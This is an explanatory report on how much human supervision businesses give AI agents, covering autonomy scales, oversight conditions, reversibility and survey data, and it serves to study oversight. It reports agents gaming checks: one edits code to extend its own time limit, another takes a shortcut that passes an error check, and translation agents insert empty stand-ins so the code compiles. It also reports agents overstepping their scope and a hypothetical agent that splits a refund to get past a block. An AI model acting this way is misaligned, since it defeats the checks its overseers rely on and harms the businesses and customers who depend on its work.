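# Minimal Supervision and No Supervision of AI Agents in Business

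## What separates minimal supervision from none

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something, such as a database, an account or a message. While a chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, an agent can read a customer's complaint, look up the order, refund the money and tell the customer. Companies now use agents for work like this in customer service, accounting, purchasing and software, and a large part of the attraction is that nobody has to watch them.

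Supervision is the work people do to direct, check, correct or stop an agent. Under minimal supervision, the agent acts alone by default, but a person makes decisions at set points or can change the outcome before harm becomes final. Under no supervision, nobody has to decide anything and nobody can change the outcome in time. In both cases the agent works alone, usually with a log of its actions and an off button, so the log and the button don't distinguish the two.

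Nobody has settled what exactly counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and note that even the leading AI companies stress different things. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition turns on a language model directing its own process and its own use of tools. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) collects the features that existing definitions mention most often. These differences matter a good deal to people who build benchmarks. For supervision the common core is enough, and a Singapore government guide, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), puts it as some degree of independent planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a goal that comes from a user. (IMDA is the country's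 Infocomm Media Development Authority.)

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...". Limited supervision is still some supervision, and the paper recommends that people approve high-stakes actions, that agents time out periodically until a person reauthorises them, and that a user can always shut an agent down. The word "direct" also leaves room for indirect supervision, such as a manager reading through the previous day's refunds. The definition concerns what a system can do with little supervision, not how much supervision a company gives it, so a shop could use a highly agentic system and still have a clerk approve each payment.

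### The agent's cycle, and where a person can step in

IMDA divides an agent into a language model that does the reasoning, written instructions that set its role and limits, a memory that holds information from earlier steps or conversations, and tools that connect the model to other systems. Through these tools, the model can write to a file, update a record or make a payment. Most agents also have controls, such as access limits and approval requirements, and logs of what happened.

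Suppose a retail company runs a refund agent, and a customer writes that a $180 coffee grinder arrived cracked. The model reads the company's instructions and the message, then drafts a plan to find the order, check it against the returns policy, confirm that the warehouse has received the returned grinder, refund the card, and email the customer. It then calls a tool to search the order database, reads the result, and uses it to choose its next step. If the search finds two orders for the same grinder, the model changes its plan. This cycle of planning, acting and reading repeats until the model judges the job finished or something stops it.

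*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, identifies where a person can step in as an agent moves from goal to plan to execution to output. Before the agent starts, a manager can cap the size of a refund or keep the agent out of the bank-transfer system ("steering"). Once a plan exists, a clerk can read it and strike out a step. While the agent works, someone can watch it, approve a payment or halt the run ("real-time monitoring"). After it finishes, an auditor can reconstruct what happened from the record ("post-hoc auditing").

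Checking finished work is the easiest of these to arrange, but it can miss a lot. Lassiter and Bent explain what researchers mean by an agent's consistency with the example of an online shop's agent that handles returns. On some attempts it confirms that the item has arrived, restocks it and refunds the customer, and on others it only refunds the customer. Somebody who checks only the amount paid would see the same result both times.

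Passi and Singh found a real case of this in a computational biology lab. The lab had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, which meant averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. The agent used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the allowed error and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed its steps.

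When an agent runs with a human "in the loop", a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human "on the loop", a person watches while the agent acts and can intervene. Lassiter and Bent reproduce an OECD scale that adds a level at each end. At one end, the system only makes recommendations, and at the other, the human is "out of the loop" and the system acts entirely on its own. The levels differ mostly in what happens when the person does nothing. If the clerk goes to lunch, a refund waits if it needs the clerk's approval, but goes through if the clerk was only supposed to be watching.

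### Five levels, from operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale, sorting agents by the role left to the user. It takes one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five levels while keeping the model and its tools the same. The same levels can describe the refund agent if we treat a clerk at the shop as the user. The paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, but for a refund that could well be the customer, who is hardly the right person to supervise it.

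At level 1 the clerk is an *operator*. The clerk handles the complaint, and the agent helps on request or offers suggestions, for example by finding the relevant clause of the returns policy or drafting a reply. The agent acts only when the clerk invokes it or accepts a suggestion.

At level 2 the clerk is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the clerk edits it, and they divide the work. The agent might check the warehouse record while the clerk phones the customer about the crack. If the agent makes a mistake, the clerk can take over its part at any moment.

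At level 3, the clerk becomes a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk for knowledge and preferences, such as whether a crack counts as transport damage if the outer box was intact. The clerk influences the work through messages, and can answer, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but may not be able to take control or edit the result directly.

Level 4 makes the clerk an *approver*. The agent contacts the clerk only when it cannot proceed alone, such as when something fails, a password is missing, or a consequential action needs approval. The shop might have specified beforehand that any refund above $200 needs approval. A level 4 agent chooses a settlement figure and asks the clerk to approve or reject it, whereas a level 3 agent asks what a fair settlement would take into account.

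At level 5 the clerk is an *observer*, and the agent makes every decision. The clerk can read the activity log but cannot give input or change the course of the work, except by using an emergency switch that shuts off all of the agent's activity. Feng and colleagues call this a fully autonomous agent and concede that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

Changing a person's role from approver to observer changes what happens when they do nothing. With an approver, a $900 refund isn't paid until a person acts, so a clerk who is busy, asleep or in doubt in effect blocks it. If the same clerk is only an observer, the refund goes through unless they notice that it is bad, understand it and act before the payment completes.

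A level 4 agent also asks a person for help when it gets stuck, whereas a level 5 agent tries one solution after another or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle. If the payment system rejects a refund because it exceeds the order value, a level 4 agent tells an approver. A level 5 agent may issue two smaller refunds instead, which an observer could later find in the log. Passi and Singh describe a real workaround of this kind. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system for automating scientific research and limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

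The off switch that remains at level 5 is also crude. To stop one wrong refund, the clerk has to stop every refund. A junior employee with a queue of waiting customers will hesitate to cause that much disruption on a suspicion.

Level 4 still leaves gaps, because the approval rule covers only the actions on the list. With a threshold of $200, nobody approves the grinder refund, and the agent handles refunds of that size much as it would at level 5. Similarly, in IMDA's workplace version of the scale, the agent contacts its approver only when something fails or when a step is critical, such as wiping a database or paying out more than a preset sum. Supervision therefore depends more on the action than on the agent, and the same agent can be under minimal supervision for large refunds and under none for small ones.

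Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a refund agent that gets its approvals from a coordinating agent could be at level 4 on their scale with no person involved. They point out that even when a person approves the actions, level 4 and level 5 agents carry similar risks if approval takes only one simple click.

### Autonomy as a choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They distinguish autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which depends on the tools it can use. An agent that can only call a calculator but works through sums all day with no user watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency but is less autonomous.

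The same distinctions apply to the refund agent. The shop could switch to a better model without changing the approval threshold. It could also remove the bank-transfer tool, so that the agent can issue only store credit, and stop requiring approvals. IMDA draws nearly the same distinction, between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (which depends mainly on its instructions and on how much people take part). Because a company can set the two separately, it can give an agent more freedom over actions that can do little damage.

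Separating autonomy from capability also bears on responsibility. On Feng and colleagues' account, somebody at the shop or at the firm that supplied the agent chose to remove the clerk from the process; it didn't happen automatically as models improved. Passi and Singh give a reason to be wary of making that choice because an agent has a good track record. A highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and the rare failure is harder to spot.

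Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. Lassiter and Bent set this scale beside two others. In the 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, higher autonomy becomes possible as capability grows. The 2025 scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grades a system by the range of tasks it can carry out unaided. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and their proposed method for measuring autonomy arguably depends on capability too. An evaluator first runs the agent on test tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark, and assigns a level based on how much help it needed. An agent that passes with no help rates as level 5.

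But that procedure measures how little help an agent *needs*, and a shop can insist on approving refunds that the agent would have got right anyway. The design-choice view is more useful to a deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) because it describes something the deployer can set.

### Three things "no supervision" can mean

People may call an agent unsupervised because it requires no human input, because it permits none, or because nobody is watching it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products, using public information and correspondence with developers. The products differ in these three ways.

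Six of the business platforms in the index, among them Microsoft Copilot Studio and Glean, can run agents that are triggered by an event, such as a new email or a database change, and carry out the task with no human involvement. These agents are unsupervised in the sense that supervision is not required, though a company could still assign someone to follow the work.

The "not permitted" sense fits two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use. Staufer and colleagues found that these offer users no way to take part during execution, which makes it hard to intervene or steer the agent until it finishes. A company can easily move from one sense to the other. IBM watsonx and n8n are among the group of six platforms, and the index found no documented way to stop an agent on either. Missing documentation doesn't prove that no stop control exists, but a company that assumes it can step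 in would do well to check.

Whether anyone is watching an agent depends more on the deployer's staffing than on the product. A business can buy an agent with a live activity feed and a pause button, then run it overnight with no one on shift. The product still matters, though, and for many of the business agents in the index, it is unclear from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

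In practice, an agent can be unsupervised in one of these senses but not another. An agent that requires no input may still have someone watching it full-time with authority to stop it (a human on the loop). Another agent may accept input at every step but have nobody to give it. Feng and colleagues' level 5 is a mixed case because the agent neither needs nor accepts input, but the user can read its logs and switch it off. They call the agent "fully autonomous" because it works without input. IMDA defines its observer more loosely, only by the absence of approvals, and the observer may audit the work afterwards.

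The same ambiguity explains an apparent contradiction in the literature about whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent, citing work from 2025, write that such agents are not yet in operation. Staufer and colleagues place Comet at levels 4 to 5, and they rate HubSpot's Breeze agents at level 5 once a company has deployed them with automatic triggers. Businesses can already buy agents that are fully autonomous in the sense that nobody takes part while they run, but agents that can do any task without oversight or control, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their top level, may well not exist.

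### A working test

Passi and Singh give four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. None of the labels so far settles whether an arrangement counts as supervision, but these conditions come closer to a test.

For the clerk at the shop, *knowledge* means understanding what the refund agent can do and how it tends to fail, for instance by accepting any photograph of an open box as proof of damage. *Observation* means being able to see and understand the agent's steps. *Control* means being able to limit or redirect the agent, say by requiring confirmation for a certain kind of payment or removing a tool. *Timely intervention* means fixing the problem before errors compound.

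Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three, and that builders have tended to supply it without them, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. A pause button is of no use to someone who can't tell when to press it. A log may not help much either. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The full record ran to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, and hardly any clerk would have time to read it.

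Their fieldwork has limits as evidence about business. It took place in a laboratory that was testing agents on set tasks, and the researchers there examined most runs after the event. So it shows how each condition can fail, without showing how often that happens in a refund department. The four conditions work best as a list of reasons why the answer to a simpler question might be no: **can someone change the outcome before harm is final?**

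If the answer is yes, the agent is under at least minimal supervision. If it is no, the agent is unsupervised for that action, whatever the dashboard looks like. A clerk who sees a bad refund but has to email the finance department to freeze it, and gets a reply on Monday, has observation without control. (Laws that require human involvement apply tests of their own, so an arrangement that passes this one may still be unlawful.)

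The question has a clock in it. A person can change the outcome only if

time to notice + time to put it right < time until harm is final.

In OpenAI's paper, Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user has the right to cancel and perhaps a good record of the purchase, but notices only when it is too late for a refund.

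Now suppose a clerk at the shop checks a sample of the previous day's refunds each morning, and a mistake takes up to 24 hours to notice and another 4 to correct. Whether this counts as supervision depends on how the shop pays refunds.

| How the shop pays | Time in which it can undo the refund | Can the next-day check change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit, frozen for three days | 72 hours | Yes, with 44 hours to spare |
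| Store credit, usable at once | Until the customer spends it | Sometimes |
| Instant bank transfer | Practically none | No |

The clerk, the sample and the log are identical in all three rows. The morning check is minimal supervision for the frozen credit but no supervision for the bank transfer, because the shop can only ask the customer to send the money back. The middle row is hard to classify because the shop cannot know in advance how long it has to undo the action. For this purpose, an action is reversible if a company can fully undo its effects at small cost within a *known* time.

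Checking a sample can count as supervision, even though most actions go unread, because an agent's mistakes often share a cause. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 refunds a day and the clerk reads 50 of them. If the agent has misread the policy and wrongly refunds worn shoes 50 times a day, the clerk's sample will contain two or three of these refunds on average. Once the clerk sees the pattern, they can search the log for the rest and cancel them while the credit is still frozen. If the refunds are bank transfers, the clerk can only prevent future mistakes. In both cases the clerk will miss a one-off mistake outside the sample, so sampling suits errors that each cost little.

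Shavit and colleagues also conclude, from the design side, that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. The order of an agent's steps matters too, because, as Lassiter and Bent note, different sequences fail in different ways if something interrupts the agent halfway. If an agent confirms a return before it pays the refund, a supervisor can stop it between the two steps without harm, but if it pays first, the money has already gone out by then.

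IMDA's guide describes how Dayos, an automation firm with headquarters in Singapore, organised its supervision around this idea when it replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. It proposes a fix, the employee who filed the ticket confirms or challenges it, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these tickets every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, such as corrections to the links between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must sign off before anything happens. The remaining 10 per cent covers high-severity work such as security changes.

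IMDA's account justifies the long two-week delay on the ground that every action in the largest group is reversible, so errors do no lasting damage. This is true of most password resets, but it can fail if the agent resets a password for an impostor. The impostor, rather than the real employee, then confirms the fix, and the audit may come two weeks after the impostor logged in. Resetting the password again takes a minute but doesn't undo the copying of any data in the meantime.

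## How much supervision business agents get in practice

Dayos has written down which tickets its agent may finish alone. Few companies publish anything so specific, so most evidence about business practice comes from interviews with people who build agents, usage records that AI suppliers keep, and surveys of executives. The usage records are the best evidence of what people actually do, but they come mostly from software work.

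### What developers built in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the most detailed account from the agent builders' perspective. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main results cover only the 86 practitioners who had an agent in production or in a pilot, and because every question was optional, each result is based on fewer than 86 answers.

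Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. For 68 per cent it was at most ten, and for 47 per cent it was fewer than five. Even a low step count doesn't guarantee that a person checks the work in time. The refund agent's whole job takes only about five steps, so with a limit of ten it could send the money before anyone looked.

The study's other headline figure is that 74 per cent of the 31 respondents who described how they check their agent's output relied on people, such as domain experts, operators or end users. The paper's summary describes these agents as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 52 per cent ticked a second model that grades the output. Human evaluation here also includes experts who grade test answers before launch, so 74 per cent is not the share of agents whose actions need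 approval.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works on its own within each task but cannot change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that was in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system), with automated checks before anything reached the real system.

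Many teams also limited the damage an agent could do, which leaves less for a person to catch. One agent diagnoses faults in live software but can only read from the system, so it writes a bug report and an engineer makes the change. The equivalent at the shop would be an agent that recommends refunds and a clerk who pays them. Agents that deal with customers had especially tight restrictions, including mandatory human approval at critical steps. Slightly more than half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, partly because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is usually nearby.

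Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and advertised the survey through Berkeley's agent events, an online course and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on the 68 per cent figure. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

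Much has probably changed since Pan and colleagues collected their data. The teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all long since overtaken. *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents* (Steele, 2026) reports two surveys of managers at large US organisations for Zapier, which sells automation software. The share with agents in production rose from 40 per cent in October 2025 to 71 per cent in September 2026. If both figures are about right, roughly two in five of the companies now running agents started after Pan and colleagues had nearly finished collecting data.

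### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can observe some of this behaviour directly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which it published in February 2026, covers millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from its API, through which other companies' software uses the model. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it can see only individual actions on the API.

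By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Newer users, with around ten sessions, interrupted about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

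People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Someone who approves every step can block a mistake by refusing it, and has little reason to interrupt. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way left to stop a mistake in progress. These users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. They may have lost little by giving up step-by-step approval, since users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, a figure cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a third option the company has since added, in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user.

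Anthropic reads the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect who stayed rather than growing trust. Users did not interrupt the other 91 per cent of turns, and the data can't show whether they were following the agent's work during them.

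Most agent turns are short enough to watch easily, with a median length of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile (only one turn in a thousand lasts longer) rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11 per cent. These questions let a person redirect the work, but only when the agent stops, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments.

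Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they would have jumped with each new model if capability alone set the limit. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

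The conclusion probably describes early 2026 correctly, but it doesn't show that people should supervise agents less. METR's five hours measure how long a person would need, while Anthropic's turns measure how long the machine ran, so the gap between them doesn't measure unused autonomy. Anthropic also warns against comparing them directly. A 50 per cent success rate is useful to a programmer, who can run the code to see whether it works, but a shop could hardly leave a refund agent unsupervised at that rate. Anthropic uses the same findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, and most of its evidence comes from software, where checking the output is unusually easy.

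### A million actions, seen one at a time

The API data covers more kinds of business. Anthropic used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as reading a file or sending a message. Claude classified 73 per cent as having a human in the loop in some way, and 80 per cent as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

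A low share of irreversible actions doesn't mean that most jobs are safe to leave alone, because one job can involve many actions. If an agent reads 99 records and then sends an email that can't be recalled, only 1 per cent of its actions are irreversible, but every job includes one. The shop's refund agent emails the customer each time, so at least one of its five or so actions per job is irreversible on Anthropic's definition. Even at 0.8 per cent, this sample includes about 8,000 irreversible actions.

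Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks, falling from 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest, such as editing a line of code, to 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, may give agents more of the complex tasks.

These percentages could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company calls its estimates an upper bound. But Anthropic cannot see what happens after an action leaves its system. A customer's finance team might approve every payment an agent proposes without those approvals appearing in the API record. Anthropic also cannot reliably link separate calls into one job or tell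 a real financial trade from a test.

Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. A sample of calls also gives more weight to agents that make many small calls, as coding agents do. The study is therefore good evidence of how programmers supervise agents, but much weaker evidence of how a refund department does.

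### One engineer and a million lines of code

Three months after Anthropic's study, Jarred Sumner, an engineer at the company, ran a project far larger than a 45-minute turn. Anthropic had bought Bun, his tool for running JavaScript programs, in December 2025. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept crashing it. Rust, another language, catches many such errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) recounts how AI agents translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 working at once.

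The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer would need more than 2,500 hours to read them all carefully, or over a year of full-time work. The original code would have kept changing in the meantime, a problem that can stretch a planned nine-month rewrite past two years, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Reading every line would have removed most of the reason for using agents.

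Sumner did much of the human work before the agents started translating. He talked with Claude for about three hours, and Claude then wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner read over the results. The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong, instead of fixing the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, agents working in the same copy of the code began interfering with each other's work by using commands that shelved or discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner banned those commands. Later, when told to get the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which met the instruction but defeated its purpose.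 Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Several checks took the place of a human reader. Two separate Claude reviewers examined each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The Rust compiler then produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through. Bun's existing test suite was the most important check. The team had written it in a third language, TypeScript, so that the same tests could run on the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

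Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform. Before merging, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running, tried various commands, read a lot of the code side by side with the original, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. This was minimal supervision, since a person was on the loop throughout and made the final decision. Merging didn't release the code to the public, so the team could still back out easily.

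Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. The whole test suite had passed, so the tests missed these errors. In one, an agent had left in a temporary number, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit the limit and crashed. A comment next to the number marked it as temporary, so a person reading that line could have caught the error, but it was one of about a million lines.

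This is Sumner's account, and Sumner works for the company whose then-unreleased model did the work. Willison (2026) independently checked one part of it by searching a personal copy of Claude Code, and found a Bun version number newer than any public release. This supports the claim that Anthropic ships the new code in its own product, but it doesn't show how good the code is.

Few business tasks have this much protection. The agents had an original to copy, a huge set of known right answers, and the chance to fail thousands of times before anyone depended on the result. A refund agent has no known right answer to check against when a customer says the grinder arrived cracked, and if it pays by instant transfer, it can't undo a mistaken refund.

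### What executives say they allow

Surveys from the second half of 2026 cover more industries but seem to contradict each other. In an EY poll of 202 AI decision-makers at large listed companies, 85 per cent of those using agents said some systems worked without real-time human involvement, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). In a survey by the network-software company Riverbed, 77 per cent required human approval in IT operations, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026). An undated survey of 545 executives by HFS Research and the services firm Genpact found nearly 80 per cent running agents in assisted or supervised modes.

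All three can be true at once. Managers at a shop that requires approval for refunds above $200 could truthfully say that some refunds go out with nobody involved, that they require human approval, and that people keep authority over the key decisions. Survey questions need to be about particular actions to be of much use.

EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders about payments and contracts. The news site VentureBeat asked 140 readers about changes to live software, and *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue, and *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the figures by type of system.

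| Type of work | What respondents reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 21% let agents initiate them | EconoTimes |
| Contracts | 19% let agents sign and execute them | EconoTimes |
| Live software | 32% of agent users allow some low-risk changes without human review; 42% expect to keep review | Plumb |
| IT operations | 77% require human approval; 90% plan to pursue autonomy | The Agile Brand Guide |
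| Chatbots and virtual agents | 59% say these can act without routine review or finish whole processes without approval | Pogorelec |

The wording of nearly every row affects what its figure means. An agent that *initiates* a payment may still need a person to release it. The 59 per cent combines systems that act within set rules with systems that complete a whole process alone, and a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours could fall into the first group. The same survey gives 56 per cent for robotic process automation, an older kind of software that repeats scripted steps and often isn't an AI agent.

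Figures by department mostly measure whether organisations use agents, not what they permit agents to do. Steele reports that in Zapier's 2026 survey, 59 per cent of organisations used agents in operations, 57 per cent in customer support and 41 per cent in finance, up from 24 per cent in finance a year earlier. In May and June, McKinsey used a stricter measure, whether respondents were scaling agents, and its figures were much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports them as 12 per cent in IT, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. Zapier's respondents all worked at US organisations with at least 1,000 employees, whereas McKinsey's came from 97 countries and companies of all sizes.

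It is also unclear whether companies are becoming more or less willing to let agents act without review. Among VentureBeat's respondents who use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some unreviewed software changes, or were building towards it, fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. Plumb notes that the two months drew on separate, self-selected groups of readers. The share also fell among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, so a change in the mix of job titles doesn't fully explain the drop. Still, companies rarely overhaul how they release software in four weeks, and the change in respondents seems at least as likely an explanation as a change in policy.

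Vendors also use surveys to argue for what they sell. Steele reports that only 30 per cent of leaders whose organisations use agents say the agents finish more than 60 per cent of their tasks without a person. The figure is 77 per cent where most agents belong to a larger automated workflow, and 8 per cent elsewhere. Zapier sells such workflows, but the gap may arise because companies connect the agents that already work well. EY reports a similar result for what it calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents. Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77 per cent of those with the full chain said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62 per cent of the others. Only 6 per cent of respondents, or about 105 people, had the full chain, and EconoTimes points out that the survey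 shows an association, not a cause.

EY's less flattering figures are harder to dismiss as marketing. Only 52 per cent of respondents had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents, and 65 per cent could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. In the past year, 99 per cent of respondents had seen at least one problem or near miss that needed someone to step in or clean up, though EY didn't ask how serious it was.

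Executives may also not know how much supervision their agents get. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) covers a survey in which people with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI. They are presumably closer to the systems than the managers who fill in most of these questionnaires. In Vanson Bourne's survey, a quarter of the companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly reported losing visibility, control or track of their agents' permissions. Pogorelec also reports that 31 per cent said people were using unapproved tools, and a manager who doesn't know about an agent can't report whether anyone supervises it.

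## Deciding which steps need a person

To handle a refund for a cracked coffee grinder, the refund agent searches a database, reads a policy, pays out $180 and sends an email. A mistaken search costs the shop almost nothing, but a mistaken payment could cost it $180, or $18,000 if the agent drops the decimal point. These steps need different levels of supervision. If a clerk has to approve every step, the shop pays for time spent approving searches. With no approval at all, the agent could pay out $18,000 without anyone checking.

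In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) similarly advises software engineers to decide how much autonomy each task deserves and what checking would justify it. An engineer may move between several levels in a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions its coding agent can take without review in that mode. The agent can read and search files, because reading changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can check and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and changes to files elsewhere, go to an automated reviewer first. A company could sort actions the same way but have a person review them.

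### What makes a step consequential

Reversibility is usually the first thing to consider, because it determines whether the shop can correct a mistake. The useful measure is the harm that remains after the shop has done what it can to reverse the action. Cancelling frozen store credit leaves a few minutes of work and perhaps an annoyed customer. The shop can't unsend an email. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date well enough, but it can't do much if the first one gave a customer someone else's address.

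The shop should consider the largest loss the tool allows as well as the typical one. Most refunds may be around $60, but a payment tool with no upper limit can still pay out $18,000. Wrongly refusing a refund can also lose the shop a customer who was worth more than the grinder.

Some actions change one thing, while others change a system or rule that other work depends on. A wrong refund affects one customer, but if the agent edits the returns policy it works from, every later refund may be wrong. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured a similar difference in software maintenance, testing five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of task. When a task changed a single object, such as an old file or a project ticket, the agents went beyond the necessary scope in 14 to 38 per cent of runs, depending on the type of work. On two groups of tasks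 involving shared systems, such as the one that routes web traffic, they did so in 60 and 77 per cent of runs.

It also matters whether anyone would notice the error. A customer owed $180 will write in if they receive $80 but probably won't if they receive $280. Overpayments therefore need more deliberate checking than underpayments of the same size.

Finally, an action may bind people outside the company. A clerk can delete an agent's internal note, but once the agent has promised a customer compensation or accepted a supplier's terms, the shop may need the other side's consent to back out. Shavit and colleagues leave open whether an agent should always need a person's approval to form a contract.

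For the refund agent, these considerations might lead to four settings.

| Setting | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Looking up orders; drafting replies; paying refunds below an approval threshold | Each error costs little |
| Act and notify | Issuing larger refunds as store credit, frozen for three days | A named clerk has time to cancel |
| Ask first | Paying larger refunds by bank transfer; making exceptions to the policy; promising compensation | The shop can't take these back by itself |
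| Never act | Raising its own limits; editing the returns policy; deleting customer records | Ordinary refunds don't require it, and one mistake could affect every customer |

A $300 refund can fall under "act and notify" or "ask first", depending on how the shop pays it. If the shop pays it as credit that is frozen at first, notifying the clerk only helps if the clerk reads the notice before the credit unfreezes.

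The last row exists because approval isn't always enough protection. A clerk with forty requests waiting might approve a change to the agent's own spending limit without thinking about it. Shavit and colleagues likewise argue that developers or deployers should block some actions entirely.

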